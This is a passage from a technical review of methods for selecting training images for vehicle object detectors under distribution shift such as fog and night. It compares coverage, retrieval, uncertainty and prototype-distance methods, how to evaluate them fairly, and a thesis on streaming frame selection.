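Here $w_{xy}$ is the mass that moves from pool image $x$ to training image $y$. The first constraint requires all the pool's mass to move. The second caps the mass each training image can receive, but an image may receive less. This makes the transport "partial", so surplus day images in the reference set do not increase the distance, whereas an ordinary Wasserstein distance would penalise them.

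With 100 pool frames and ten reference images, each chosen frame can represent ten pool frames. Leaving out the common factor of 1/100, one tunnel frame saves 8 × 49 = 392, because all eight tunnel frames are very close to it. A night frame saves 25 for itself and 25 − 4 = 21 for each of nine others, or 214 in all. A black frame saves 2 × 81 = 162. A greedy algorithm that always takes the largest saving therefore first chooses one tunnel frame, three night frames and one black frame. Every night frame is then within a distance of 2 of a chosen one, so another night frame saves only 4. That is still more than the 1 saved by a day frame, so the last five choices are also night frames.

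Covering selects the same final ten as k-centre, but in a different order. With a budget of four, k-centre would include a black frame and covering would not. In the second pool, selecting an isolated oddity lowers the objective by only 49 or 81, so covering takes three night frames first and then uses the other seven labels on oddities. Three frames may be too few to teach a detector about night. Under the objective, a region is almost covered once a nearby image can receive its mass, regardless of how many examples training needs.

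The relative size of the two datasets also matters. If the reference set in the example held 100 images instead of ten, each chosen frame could represent only one pool frame. A black frame would save 81, a tunnel frame 49 and a night frame 25, so the rule would select the ten most distant frames. Users can avoid this by drawing a smaller sample from the reference set.

Finding the best set is computationally intractable for large pools. Kawano and colleagues prove that the saving is submodular, meaning that adding an image to a set never saves more than adding it to a subset of that set. For such problems, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 63% of the largest possible saving. The greedy algorithm is still slow, because it solves a transport problem for every candidate at every step. A faster version solves one transport problem per step and uses the solution to estimate how much extra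 capacity at each candidate would save.

In their driving test, the development data were 1,500 images from KITTI, which contains only daytime scenes, and the application data were 3,000 images from BDD100K, which also contains night scenes. The researchers compared ResNet-50 embeddings of the images and showed each method's first three choices. Covering chose night scenes, the main pattern missing from KITTI. A local outlier method mostly chose isolated oddities, such as a truck crossing the street or an out-of-focus picture. Core-set selection also mostly chose oddities, but one of its three choices was a night scene.

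With three images per method, the comparison is only an illustration, and nobody trained a detector on the selections. Each chosen image could also represent only two pool images, itself and one other, so a sufficiently distant outlier could still have been chosen. In a quantitative test on handwritten digits, zeros made up 0.5% of the development data and 10% of the application data. On average, 71% of the 30 images chosen by an exact solver for the covering problem were zeros, a higher share than any competing method achieved.

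Memory use grows with the product of the two dataset sizes. At four bytes per entry, the table of distances between a pool of 2 million images and a reference set of 12,000 would take almost 100 gigabytes. Kawano and colleagues also warn that their rule may overlook infrequent patterns that matter as much as frequent ones. An example in driving is a pedestrian lying on the road.

### Coverage of concepts

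Coverage need not rely on distances between whole images. In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an embedding as a long list of mostly zero values. Many of the values correspond to a recurring visual pattern, or concept, such as an object part, a texture or a kind of background. If $a_c(x)$ is the strength of concept $c$ in image $x$, the basic score of a selected set is

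$$F(S)=\sum_{c}\log\Big(1+\sum_{x\in S}a_c(x)\Big)$$

The logarithm makes repetition less valuable. Adding one unit of a concept absent from the set raises its term by 0.69, while adding one unit of a concept that already totals 100 raises its term by 0.01. An image that combines several scarce concepts can therefore add more than one with a single very strange feature.

A one-off dirt pattern on the lens is also a scarce concept. To avoid favouring it, the full method gives each image extra credit for concepts in other images whose nearest neighbours include it. Night scenes in a pool would earn credit from one another, but an image unlike the others would earn little.

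The evidence comes from image classification and training models on image-text pairs. The table shows the average accuracy over three runs when each method keeps 10% of the training images. For Waterbirds and Spawrious, it shows the accuracy on the group of images that the model classifies least accurately, typically those with misleading backgrounds.

| Dataset | Random | k-centre | Concept coverage |
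|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds (bird species) | 35.6 | 31.6 | 42.9 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 21.9 | 16.6 | 23.9 |
| Waterbirds | 52.3 | 57.5 | 68.6 |
| Spawrious | 63.8 | 71.3 | 74.3 |

K-centre did worse than random selection at telling similar species and car models apart, but better when familiar objects appeared against unusual backgrounds. The second task is more like detecting cars in snow, but Zhang and colleagues test neither detection nor weather. Their selection also starts from an empty set. To fill gaps in an existing reference set, developers would need to include that set's concepts in the calculation from the start.

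### Retrieval and closeness to a known target

Developers who already know where a detector fails can search for more images like the ones it fails on. *TALISMAN*, a method by Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), needs only a few examples, such as three to five images of motorcycles at night. It scores similarity by comparing regions instead of whole images, so a small motorcycle is not averaged together with the road and sky.

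The algorithm trains a detector on the current labels and computes an embedding for each marked object in the example images. It does the same for each region of a pool image that the detector proposes as a possible object. The similarity $s_{qx}$ between an example image $q$ and a pool image $x$ is the highest cosine similarity between any of their regions. The algorithm then picks a set $S$ that maximises one of two totals, given the example set $Q$:

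$$\text{graph cut: } 2\sum_{x\in S}\sum_{q\in Q}s_{qx}$$

$$\text{facility location: } \sum_{q\in Q}\max_{x\in S}s_{qx}+\sum_{x\in S}\max_{q\in Q}s_{qx}$$

Annotators label the chosen images, the detector trains again from its starting weights, and the cycle repeats with the improved embedding. Each image adds a fixed amount to the graph-cut total, whatever else is in the set, so ten copies of the best match would score as well as ten different matches. Facility location rewards a set for matching every example, but its second sum has the same weakness. A pool of consecutive video frames would need a separate duplicate filter.

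Kothawade and colleagues tested two versions of their method on BDD100K, targeting motorcycles and bicycles at night, and pedestrians at night, in rain and on highways. Both versions beat random choice, core-set selection and several uncertainty methods by about 5 to 14 points of AP on these rare combinations. For motorcycles and bicycles at night, overall mAP was also 2 to 4 points higher. Each run started with only about 350 labelled images, in which the researchers had made the targeted combination ten times rarer than the rest of its class. A detector that has already seen thousands of night images would probably gain less.

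Another option is to select images that resemble the target domain as a whole. *Optimizing Object Detection via Metric-driven Training Data Selection*, by Zhou, Guo and colleagues, describes a winning entry to the second DataCV Challenge that does this. Entrants could use 8,000 images from a source pool of 178,810 labelled images, drawn from seven datasets, to train a detector for footage from 100 stationary street cameras. The team first used a large detector to label target images automatically. They then trained a second detector on those labels, ran it on the source images and calculated its AP on each one from the existing human labels. They used the images with the highest AP as the training set.

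Selecting by per-image AP ranks images in roughly the opposite order from distance-based selection, because it favors images that a detector adapted to the target already handles well. On one of the two test sets, training on 8,000 random COCO images gave an AP of 0.189 on a scale of 0 to 1. Choosing images by feature distance gave 0.209, and choosing them by per-image AP gave 0.230. The COCO part of the pool had only 12,251 images, so the 0.041 gain from per-image AP came largely from leaving out the least suitable third.

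Per-image AP reflects whether a target detector recognises the objects themselves, which feature distance can miss. It may also favour easy images with a few large objects, and Zhou and colleagues do not separate the two effects. The method needs labels on the source images, so it can save training time but not annotation. Like retrieval, it also needs examples of the target, so it cannot be used for conditions that nobody has anticipated.

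### The detector's own uncertainty

Distance scores do not directly measure a detector's mistakes, as the mismatch between fog and rain on ACDC showed. Uncertainty-based selection uses the detector's predictions instead. It is a form of active learning, in which a model trains, helps choose the next images for people to label, and trains again.

A common uncertainty score is entropy. For a region with predicted probability $p$ for a class, it is

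$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The entropy is 0.69 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.20 when $p = 0.95$. Kothawade and colleagues take the highest entropy over the classes for each of 300 regions and average these values. A motorcycle that the model is unsure about, in an image whose other 299 regions are clear patches of road, therefore adds only about 0.002 to the image's score. This helps explain why entropy can miss small, rare objects.

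Other methods train several detectors, or run one detector many times while randomly switching off parts of it, and select the images on which the outputs disagree. Disagreement is usually a better signal, but measuring it requires processing every pool image several times.

Scores based on a detector's own confidence miss its confident mistakes. If a detector mistakes a snow-covered bush for a pedestrian with 98% confidence, the image gets a low score and stays unlabelled. Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Generative Verification*, use a separate network that predicts the label again from only the pixels inside the predicted box. The image scores high when this network disagrees with a confident detector. They report gains of about one mAP50 point per round on COCO. The method can't catch objects that the detector misses entirely, because they have no box to check, and such misses can be the main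 problem in fog or darkness.

### Distance to class prototypes

The same two researchers combine distance with the detector's predictions in a second method. In *Distance to Class Prototypes*, Zhang and Gong (2026) train a detector so that embeddings of objects in the same class move together and those of different classes move apart. They then store 1,000 embeddings of confident detections from the labelled images as prototypes. A new detection with embedding $z$, predicted class $c$ and confidence $p$ gets the score

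$$u=\big(1-\max_i \cos(z,a_i^c)\big)\,p$$

where $a_i^c$ is the $i$-th prototype of class $c$. The image's score is the average over its three most confident detections. Using the nearest prototype avoids the problem of averages that fall between clusters: sailing boats and motorboats can both be typical boats without looking alike.

A detection with confidence 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6 to its nearest prototype scores (1 − 0.6) × 0.9 = 0.36. A typical car with similarity 0.95 and the same confidence scores 0.045, and a spurious box with similarity 0.2 and confidence 0.02 scores 0.016. Weighting by confidence keeps spurious boxes from dominating the selection. In later rounds on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, removing the confidence weight lowered mAP50 by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

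Zhang and Gong started with 2,000 labelled VOC images and added 1,000 at a time. After the second addition, their method reached an mAP50 of 69.78, compared with 68.39 for random choice, 68.70 for entropy, 68.57 for core-set selection and 69.26 for an ensemble of three detectors. They ran only their own method and random choice, and took the other results from earlier papers, so differences in code may explain part of the gaps.

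The special training mattered more on COCO than on VOC. After the first addition on VOC, the same distance rule without special training scored 67.59, which was 0.18 below the full method and 1.25 above random choice. After two additions on COCO, it scored 29.57, compared with 29.67 for random choice and 30.51 for the full method.

A serious weakness of the method in bad weather is that it gives a score of zero to any image in which the detector finds nothing. Zero is appropriate for a black frame, but a foggy road with three undetected pedestrians wrongly gets the same score. Measuring the distance between whole images can still flag the foggy road. The published tests do not cover this case because the pool and the labelled images always came from the same distribution.

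### Rare images and difficult images

A rare object has few similar examples in the training data, so adding more should help. More examples may not help at all with a difficult object, such as a car almost entirely hidden behind a wall, because it provides too little evidence for a confident answer. Jiang and colleagues link rarity to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and difficulty to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the scene. Detectors make mistakes on both kinds of object, so selecting data by error or uncertainty picks up both.

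They tested the distinction on vehicle detection in the Waymo Open Dataset, using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Each method chose 1,268 vehicles from the unlabelled data, about 3% of those available. Vehicles longer than 7 metres served as a known rare group.

| Selection method | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
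| Disagreement, without difficult objects | 24.6% |
| Low density under a normalising flow | 30.6% |
| Low density, without difficult objects | 31.9% |

A crude filter for difficult objects removed those with 200 or fewer laser points and those at least 50 metres away. It still almost doubled the share of large vehicles among the objects on which the detectors disagreed. Much of the disagreement had therefore come from poor visibility. The density score, a distance score in the sense used here, needed the filter much less.

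The choice also affected accuracy. Jiang and colleagues' combined method, with automatic labels for the objects it did not choose, raised AP on large vehicles by 31% over an ordinary semi-supervised baseline. Using the true labels to select the detector's worst mistakes did not bring the same improvement. Selecting vehicles by their true size helped with large vehicles but not with the rest, which shows the drawback of defining rarity by one known attribute.

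Weather makes this distinction harder to draw, because fog can be rare in the training data and also hide the edges a detector needs. More foggy examples can teach a detector to recognise faint outlines, but not to find a car that left no trace in the image. The black frames are an extreme case, since they have the highest distance in the pool and contain nothing to learn from. A camera counterpart to the lidar filter would have to remove unusable images but keep those with dense fog that are still readable. A simple brightness or contrast cut-off could easily remove both.

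### Labels for distant images

The images that a distance score ranks highest are often the hardest to label, because fog and darkness obscure objects for annotators as well as for the detector. Labelling errors can also produce unusual scores. When Jiang and colleagues ranked the existing human-labelled vehicles by rarity, they found a few wrong boxes among the rarest.

Automatic labelling is cheaper, but it tends to be weakest on the same images. In the Waymo experiments, a detector trained mostly on automatic labels did as well on common vehicles as one trained entirely on human labels, but its AP on large vehicles was 43.6 out of 100, compared with 60.2. Jiang and colleagues therefore had people label the rare objects and software label the rest.

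In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) recorded campus, highway, residential and rural routes in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and darkness. They labelled 750 images by hand for testing, 30 for each combination of route and condition plus 30 from the campus in good light. SAM3, a large foundation model that finds objects from text prompts, labelled the rest of the 156,345 images. The researchers then trained YOLOv8, a detector fast enough for use in a car, on these automatic labels alone.

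YOLOv8's mAP50:95, averaged over the 24 adverse combinations, rose from 34.2 to 50.2 out of 100, close to SAM3's 56.1. It rose by 28.7 points on foggy highways and by 32.7 on residential streets in direct sunlight. Part of the improvement probably has little to do with weather. Before the additional training, YOLOv8 scored only 41.7 on the campus route in good light, so it also had to adapt to the cameras and surroundings. The training and test images were sampled every half second from the same recordings, so the training set may have included close neighbours of the test images, though not the test images themselves. Gohari and colleagues also did not train a version on human labels, so it is unclear how much the automatic labels reduced accuracy.

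Averaged over the four routes, SAM3's mAP was 61 in fog but 45 in darkness, and it fell to 27 on unlit highways. Labeling with SAM3 could save much of the annotation work in fog, but on unlit highways it would pass many errors on to the new detector. Human labels also have limits, because the annotators marked only objects they could identify. A pedestrian whom nobody could see in the image therefore counts neither as a missed object in the test nor as an example in training.

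## How to test whether selection helped

Adding 2,000 labelled images to a training set usually improves a detector, no matter how the developers chose them. A test of selection therefore has to separate the effect of choosing those particular images from the effect of having more data.

### The matched-budget comparison

Suppose developers have trained a detector on 10,000 images, mostly from clear days, and can afford to label 2,000 more from a pool of 50,000. The table gives invented results, with mAP on a scale of 0 to 100.

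| Training set | Images | mAP, clear | mAP, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing images | 10,000 | 50 | 28 |
| Existing images and 2,000 random ones | 12,000 | 51 | 32 |
| Existing images and 2,000 selected ones | 12,000 | 50 | 35 |
| Existing images and the whole pool | 60,000 | 54 | 38 |

The detector trained on selected images scores seven points higher at night than the old one. Randomly chosen images would have added four of those points, so the selection method accounts for three. A study that left out the random-choice result in the second row would overstate the method's effect by more than a factor of two.

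The last row gives the score from training on the whole pool, which serves as a ceiling for selection. At night, random choice scores six points below it, and selection closes half of that gap. If training on the whole pool had scored only 33, no selection rule could have gained much over random choice, and the developers would have done better to record new images. Selection can exceed the ceiling when the pool contains many unsuitable images, because a well-chosen subset can then be a better training set than the whole pool.

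Differences in training time can also distort the comparison. Developers often fix the number of passes through the data. With 12 passes and 16 images per step, the detector trains for 7,500 steps on the existing images, 9,000 on each of the two enlarged sets and 45,000 on the whole pool. Some of the improvement over the old detector may therefore come from longer training, and the same is true of the fog experiment by Doan and colleagues. Training on the existing images for 9,000 steps as well would show whether it does. The whole pool is harder to match, because in 9,000 steps the detector would see each image only 2.4 times on average and might still be far from its best. It is safer to report the whole-pool result twice, once after 9,000 steps and once after training until the score on separate validation images stops rising.

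Results also vary with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images. Suppose a detector's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across repeated runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.7, so even if two methods are equally good, a gap of a point or more will appear about one time in six. With five runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between their mean scores falls to 0.3, and a one-point gap is unlikely to arise by chance. The random baseline needs a fresh draw of images for each run as well as a fresh seed, because a draw that contains 20 snow images on average may well contain 12 or 28.

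### Results by condition

In the invented table, selection scores one point lower than random choice on clear images. If nine test images in ten were clear, the average weighted by image count would be 49.1 for random choice and 48.5 for selection, so selection would look harmful. With equal numbers of clear and night images, the averages would be 41.5 and 42.5, so it would look useful. Both averages are correct, but separate scores are needed to show that selection does worse on clear images and better on night images.

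A test set that mirrors ordinary driving can contain too few images of rare conditions to score them reliably. *Data selection method for assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Trinh, Anwar and Mercelis, 2024) selects validation recordings to match a mix of road types and weather that experts specify in advance. In its example, the weather is 80% sunny, 17% rainy and 3% foggy, with no snow. A thousand test images in those proportions would include only 30 with fog. It makes more sense to test on at least a few hundred images of each condition and then weight the scores by how often each condition occurs.

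Some conditions are harder than others for any model, which can completely hide the effect of a shift. The clearest example comes from text. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, trained a model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews in four product categories. Its accuracy was 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, which was absent from training. A model trained on clothing reviews reached 83.0% on clothing, so the shift had lowered accuracy by almost eight points. Comparing the first model's two scores hides this loss because clothing reviews are easier to rate.

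The equivalent for driving is a control detector trained on night images and tested at night. The gap between its score and the day-trained detector's score is the part of the performance drop at night that better training data could recover. Both detectors should train on the same number of images, since a control trained on fewer images would make the gap look too small.

### Average scores and ratios

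Studies of corrupted images usually condense many test conditions into one or two numbers. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, apply 15 corruptions at five severities to each test image. Their mean performance under corruption is

$$\text{mPC}=\frac{1}{15\times 5}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\ \sum_{s=1}^{5}P(c,s)$$

where $P(c,s)$ is the detector's score under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Relative performance under corruption divides this by the score on clean images:

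$$\text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

The resilience rate in *RoboBEV* (2023), a benchmark for systems that turn several camera views into a top-down map, has the same form. It uses the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in an object's position, size, orientation, speed and attributes. For corruption $i$ at three severities $l$,

$$RR_i=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\text{NDS}_{i,l}}{3\times\text{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

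Averaged over all corruptions, the resilience rate is simply rPC with NDS in place of average precision.

A ratio of this kind can rank detectors in the wrong order. Here are three invented ones:

| Detector | Clean | Corrupted | Ratio | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 24 | 60% | 16 |
| B | 38 | 25 | 66% | 13 |
| C | 30 | 21 | 70% | 9 |

Detector C has the best ratio and the smallest loss, but it is the worst of the three on both clean and corrupted images, so the choice is between A and B. That choice depends on how often the car drives in bad conditions. If a share $q$ of its driving is in such conditions and every point counts equally, A leads B by $2(1-q)-q=2-3q$ points on average. B is therefore better only if bad conditions make up more than two thirds of driving, or if errors in them are more serious.

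The same thing happens with real detectors, on a smaller scale. In the COCO results of Michaelis and colleagues, RetinaNet scored 35.6 on clean images and 17.8 on corrupted ones, a ratio of 50.1%. Cascade R-CNN scored higher on both, at 40.4 and 20.1, but its ratio was lower, at 49.7%. The ratio can also rise when the drop in score from clean to corrupted images stays the same. With a larger backbone, Faster R-CNN's clean score rose from 36.3 to 41.3 and its corrupted score from 18.2 to 23.4. The drop was about 18 points with either backbone, but the ratio rose from 50% to 57%.

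This matters for selection because a method that fills a fixed training set with night and snow images may lower the clear-weather score, which by itself raises the ratio. Michaelis and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking detectors by mPC and asking for all three numbers. Another option is the corruption error in *RoboBEV*, which is a detector's shortfall from a perfect score under corruption divided by the same shortfall for a fixed baseline detector. With A as the baseline, the corruption errors of B and C are 75/76 = 0.99 and 79/76 = 1.04, which puts C last.

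*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested 33 such top-down models with eight corruptions. Models with higher clean scores generally had higher corrupted scores too, but not necessarily higher resilience rates. A study of selection should therefore report the clean score, the corrupted score and the results for each condition, and use the ratio to describe where a gain came from.

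### Three levels of test

The easiest test uses new images of conditions already in the training set, such as fog for a detector trained on fog. A harder test uses a new member of a familiar family of disturbances, such as snow for a detector trained on fog, or one kind of noise for a detector trained on another. The hardest test uses a family absent from training, such as a dead camera for a detector trained only on bad weather. Improvement on the easiest test is not evidence that the detector will also improve on the hardest.

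Selection makes it harder to hold out a condition. If snow is absent from the reference set but present in the pool, a snow test measures whether the method found the snow images. If the pool has no snow either, the test measures whether the selected images help in snow anyway. Both are worth testing, but in separate experiments. Snow can also enter through the validation images used for tuning or the data used to train the embedding network. For example, noise and blur are not held-out conditions for the embedding by Becker and colleagues, which learned from noisy and blurred images.

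Michaelis and colleagues ask developers to train without any of their 15 test corruptions. They supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and a change in colour saturation. The test set contains other kinds of noise and blur, so some of the test corruptions are new to a method tuned on these four but similar to the ones it was tuned on.

*RESBev*, by Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), includes a test on held-out disturbances, although it does not select data. Its module for top-down models predicts the current features of the map from the previous frame and the car's motion, then corrects the prediction using the current images, which may be damaged. The researchers trained the module on five disturbances: fog, excessive brightness, lost frames, and two adversarial attacks (FGSM and PGD), which change pixels slightly in whatever way harms the model most. They then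 tested it on those five and on five others: snow, darkness, crashed cameras, random noise, and a third adversarial attack (C&W).

The table shows four models' IoU scores for marking the area covered by vehicles, on a scale of 0 to 100 and averaged over three severities. Each pair gives the score without RESBev, then the score with it.

| Model | Clean | Five disturbances used in training | Five other disturbances |
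|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0, 33.3 | 10.0, 29.0 | 9.2, 28.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7, 55.9 | 15.5, 32.8 | 16.0, 33.1 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8, 43.1 | 16.1, 31.6 | 14.0, 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7, 47.0 | 23.4, 38.8 | 24.6, 39.5 |

The module worked as well on disturbances not used in training as on those that were. In 3D object detection, it raised BEVFormer's NDS from 33.8 to 51.1 on the training disturbances and from 27.9 to 50.8 on the new ones.

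However, most of the new disturbances closely resemble old ones. Snow is similar to fog, and the third attack is similar to the first two. Darkness and brightness both multiply every pixel by a factor, which is below one for darkness and above one for brightness. A crashed camera and a lost frame both remove some of the six views. Only random noise has no obvious counterpart, so four of the five tests are at the middle level.

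The results also depend heavily on the previous frame. As artificial snow grew heavier, the score of LSS fell from 17.7 to 4.8 without RESBev but only from 28.4 to 28.3 with it. On the disturbances used in training, the prediction from the previous frame alone gave LSS a score of 26.7, against 29.0 for the complete module. A detector that works on single images has no previous frame to use. The split into five disturbances for training and five unseen ones is a good model for a selection study if the second group includes more disturbances that are truly unlike the first. However, the small difference between the groups is no reason to expect the same from selected training images.

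### Test images and their limits

No public dataset combines real bad weather, many labelled objects and control over severity. The table summarises five that researchers use or could use.

| Dataset | Contents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Real fog, night, rain and snow | Few objects of the rarer classes |
| DAWN | 1,027 real images of fog, rain, snow and sand | No official division into training and test sets |
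| Foggy Driving | 101 real images of fog | Too small for reliable comparisons |
| SHIFT | 2.5 million simulated frames with controlled weather and light | Simulated appearance |
| DRIVE-C | 600 artificially degraded clips made from 10 real ones | No boxes, and only 10 scenes |

ACDC divides its images evenly among its four conditions. *SHIFT*, by Sun, Segu and colleagues, compares driving datasets and lists ACDC as supporting only semantic segmentation. Mahin and colleagues have since tested detectors on ACDC, but a few bounding boxes can change the night scores for buses and trucks by several points.

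The descriptions of DAWN and Foggy Driving come from Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. They found clean labels for 889 of the DAWN images, or about 190 to 260 per condition. DAWN has no official split, so two studies may test on different images and report scores that only look comparable. Only 33 of the Foggy Driving images have fine annotations, so a two-point gain on those images would be weak evidence that a selection method helped.

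SHIFT solves the problem of size. Sun and colleagues generated 4,850 driving sequences in the CARLA simulator, which let them change the weather or the time of day while keeping everything else comparable. In some sequences the conditions change gradually during the drive. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on clear simulated days had an mAP of 46.9 in those conditions, 41.3 in rain, 37.3 at dawn and dusk, 21.0 in fog and 15.4 at night. Sun and colleagues also trained the same types of detector on BDD100K and found similar trends and the same ranking of methods.

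Simulated and real data can show the same trends and still differ in some conditions. The simulated fog more than halved the mAP, while the real fog in ACDC left the mAP50 of YOLO11m unchanged in the study by Mahin and colleagues. These results don't contradict each other, because the fog density, detectors and metrics all differ. But a method that fills its budget with fog images could appear to work very well on SHIFT and make no difference on ACDC.

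*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) contains 10 dashboard-camera clips, each with 60 degraded copies, one for each of 12 corruptions at five severities. The degraded and clean frames line up pixel for pixel, which is ideal for checking whether a distance score rises with severity. The dataset has no bounding boxes, so it can't be used to compute mAP, but one can measure how far a detector's output on a degraded frame departs from its output on the clean one. The 76,800 degraded frames come from only 43 seconds of driving, recorded on two days in Michigan. The development and test halves both draw on every scene, so anyone who tunes a method on one half and tests it on the other should first re-divide the clips by scene.

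### Whether the shift appears depends on the task

A test can also miss a shift because its task is too easy. Koh and colleagues trained a model on BDD100K to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as cars, buses and traffic lights, appear in an image, without locating or counting them. Its accuracy was 87.1% on a mixture of daytime and other images, and 89.7% on images from night, dawn and dusk alone. When they trained it on images from New York and tested it on images from California, accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 86.9%. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.3 points.

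Detectors on the same dataset do much worse at night. Koh and colleagues suggest that noticing a pair of tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around a dark car. It may also have helped that about half the training images were from outside daytime hours, so darkness was not new to the model. Night images may also contain fewer kinds of object, so a model that answers "absent" would be right more often.

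Anyone who used this task to compare selection methods would have found nothing for selection to fix and might have concluded that selection is useless at night. Koh and colleagues left the dataset out of their main benchmark for this reason and recommend harder driving tasks, such as detection. It is safest to test with the detector, classes and overlap threshold that the car will use.

### Missed objects at the working threshold

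Even an mAP from the right detector does not show how many objects a car would miss at the confidence threshold it uses. The car discards boxes below that threshold, so it misses any object whose only box falls below it. mAP summarises all thresholds at once and depends only on the order of the confidences.

Suppose a test set contains four cars. On a clear day, the detector finds them with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and returns one false box at 0.2. In fog, every confidence is half as high. The ranking is the same, so AP is 1 in both cases. But if the driving system discards boxes below 0.5, it detects all four cars on the clear day and none in the fog.

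Taylor and colleagues study how to set this threshold for each kind of weather without retraining the detector, YOLOv8x. They use conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold on labelled calibration images so that the expected error on new images stays within a budget. For $n$ calibration images from one weather condition, let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the average fraction of objects per image that the detector misses at threshold $\tau$. With a miss budget of $\alpha$, the method takes the highest threshold that satisfies

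$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The added term is a safety margin for small samples. For a budget of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.4% of the objects in 128 calibration images, but only 12% with 10 images.

On DAWN, the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 random splits into calibration and test halves, keeping near-identical images in the same half. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the average miss fraction between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back within the budget but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image, too many for any car to act on.

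The guarantee covers the average over many images of a weather condition, so results on a single foggy drive can be far worse. It also requires the calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning that they behave like random draws from one collection. Fog denser than the calibration fog violates this requirement. The car must also identify the weather, but the camera-based classifiers that Taylor and colleagues tried could not recognize fog reliably. The detector never finds 11% to 18% of the objects at any usable confidence, so no threshold can meet a much smaller budget for missed objects.

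Because the number of false alarms added per miss avoided varies so widely, Taylor and colleagues propose that the user choose how many false alarms, $\lambda$, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The system then keeps a box if its estimated probability of being real is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 9.1% for $\lambda = 10$. The probabilities come from a model fitted to BDD100K and were too low in DAWN fog, where 17% of the boxes near that threshold were real. With $\lambda$ fixed, using a separate threshold for each kind of weather changed the total error, counting each miss as $\lambda$ false alarms, by no more than 3%. A version that adds a guarantee on misses is only planned.

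For data selection, the most useful part of this work is its measurement method. Changing a threshold only trades misses against false alarms, whereas better training images can reduce both. A study could set each detector's threshold so that it misses 20% of objects at night, then compare false boxes per image between detectors trained on randomly chosen images and those trained on selected images. A drop from 100 with random choice to 40 with selection would be a real improvement, regardless of any change in mAP.

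## Choosing frames from a continuous stream of driving video

A car has to accept or reject each frame as it arrives, without seeing the frames that follow. The distances between frames also change, because the embedding changes whenever the detector trains on accepted frames. *Novelty-Aware Frame Selection for Streaming Object Detection* (Lindberg, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, is the most direct test of distance-based selection in this setting. It found that distance-based selection beat random choice by a small margin.

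The images came from the Zenseact Open Dataset (ZOD), a collection of road scenes from 14 European countries. Lindberg first trained FCOS, a single-pass object detector, on 2,000 daytime city images. The other 87,972 training images then arrived once each, in thirteen blocks. The blocks began with daytime city scenes, then covered rain, snow, twilight and night in the city, and ended with larger urban roads, highways and the countryside. Every image already had labels, so the budget limited training rather than annotation. The images are separate snapshots, often from different drives, so this stream lacks the near-identical consecutive frames of real video.

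### The selection loop

The program works through the stream as follows:

1. A copy of the detector, the scorer, turns the new image into an embedding of 2,048 numbers and computes its Mahalanobis distance from the reference set. At first, this set consists of the 2,000 city images.
2. The filter accepts the image if the distance reaches a threshold and discards it otherwise. The threshold is the distance that 20% of the reference images reach or exceed.
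3. Accepted images collect in a buffer. When the buffer holds 32, the detector trains on them for eight steps and the buffer empties.
4. After 50 full buffers, or 1,600 accepted images, the current detector replaces the old scorer. It computes new embeddings for the reference set, which now includes up to 1,500 accepted images as well as the original 2,000.
5. The program fits a new mean and covariance matrix to these embeddings and resets the threshold, so that 20% of the reference images reach it again.

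Steps 4 and 5 should be done together because distances are only meaningful within one embedding space. If training had doubled the length of every embedding vector, a new scorer with the old mean and threshold would score even the original city images as distant.

Lindberg tried two kinds of memory for the accepted images. A window keeps the most recent ones, while a reservoir keeps a random sample of everything accepted so far. The thesis also compares two ways of scoring. One fits a single Gaussian to the whole reference set. The other fits one Gaussian to the original images and another to the memory, and uses the smaller distance.

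As a one-dimensional example of a refresh, suppose day images have a mean of 0 and night images a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A filter that starts with day images accepts images at least 1.28 from the mean, which is 20% of day images and 99.7% of night images. After 1,500 night images have joined the 2,000 day images, a refresh moves the mean to 1.7 and sets the threshold at 2.8 from it. The filter then accepts about 29% of night images and 13% of day images. A filter with a single mean also rejects a dusk image at 2, between the two clusters, because it is close to the combined mean. A filter with two Gaussians accepts that image because it is 2 away from both means.

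### Why the frozen filter accepted 77% of the stream

In one version, Lindberg froze the scorer, the reference set and the threshold after the first 2,000 images. The filter was meant to accept 20% of the stream but accepted 77% overall and close to 100% at twilight and night. The acceptance rate passed 80% before the end of the first block, which contains cloudy city days much like those in the original images.

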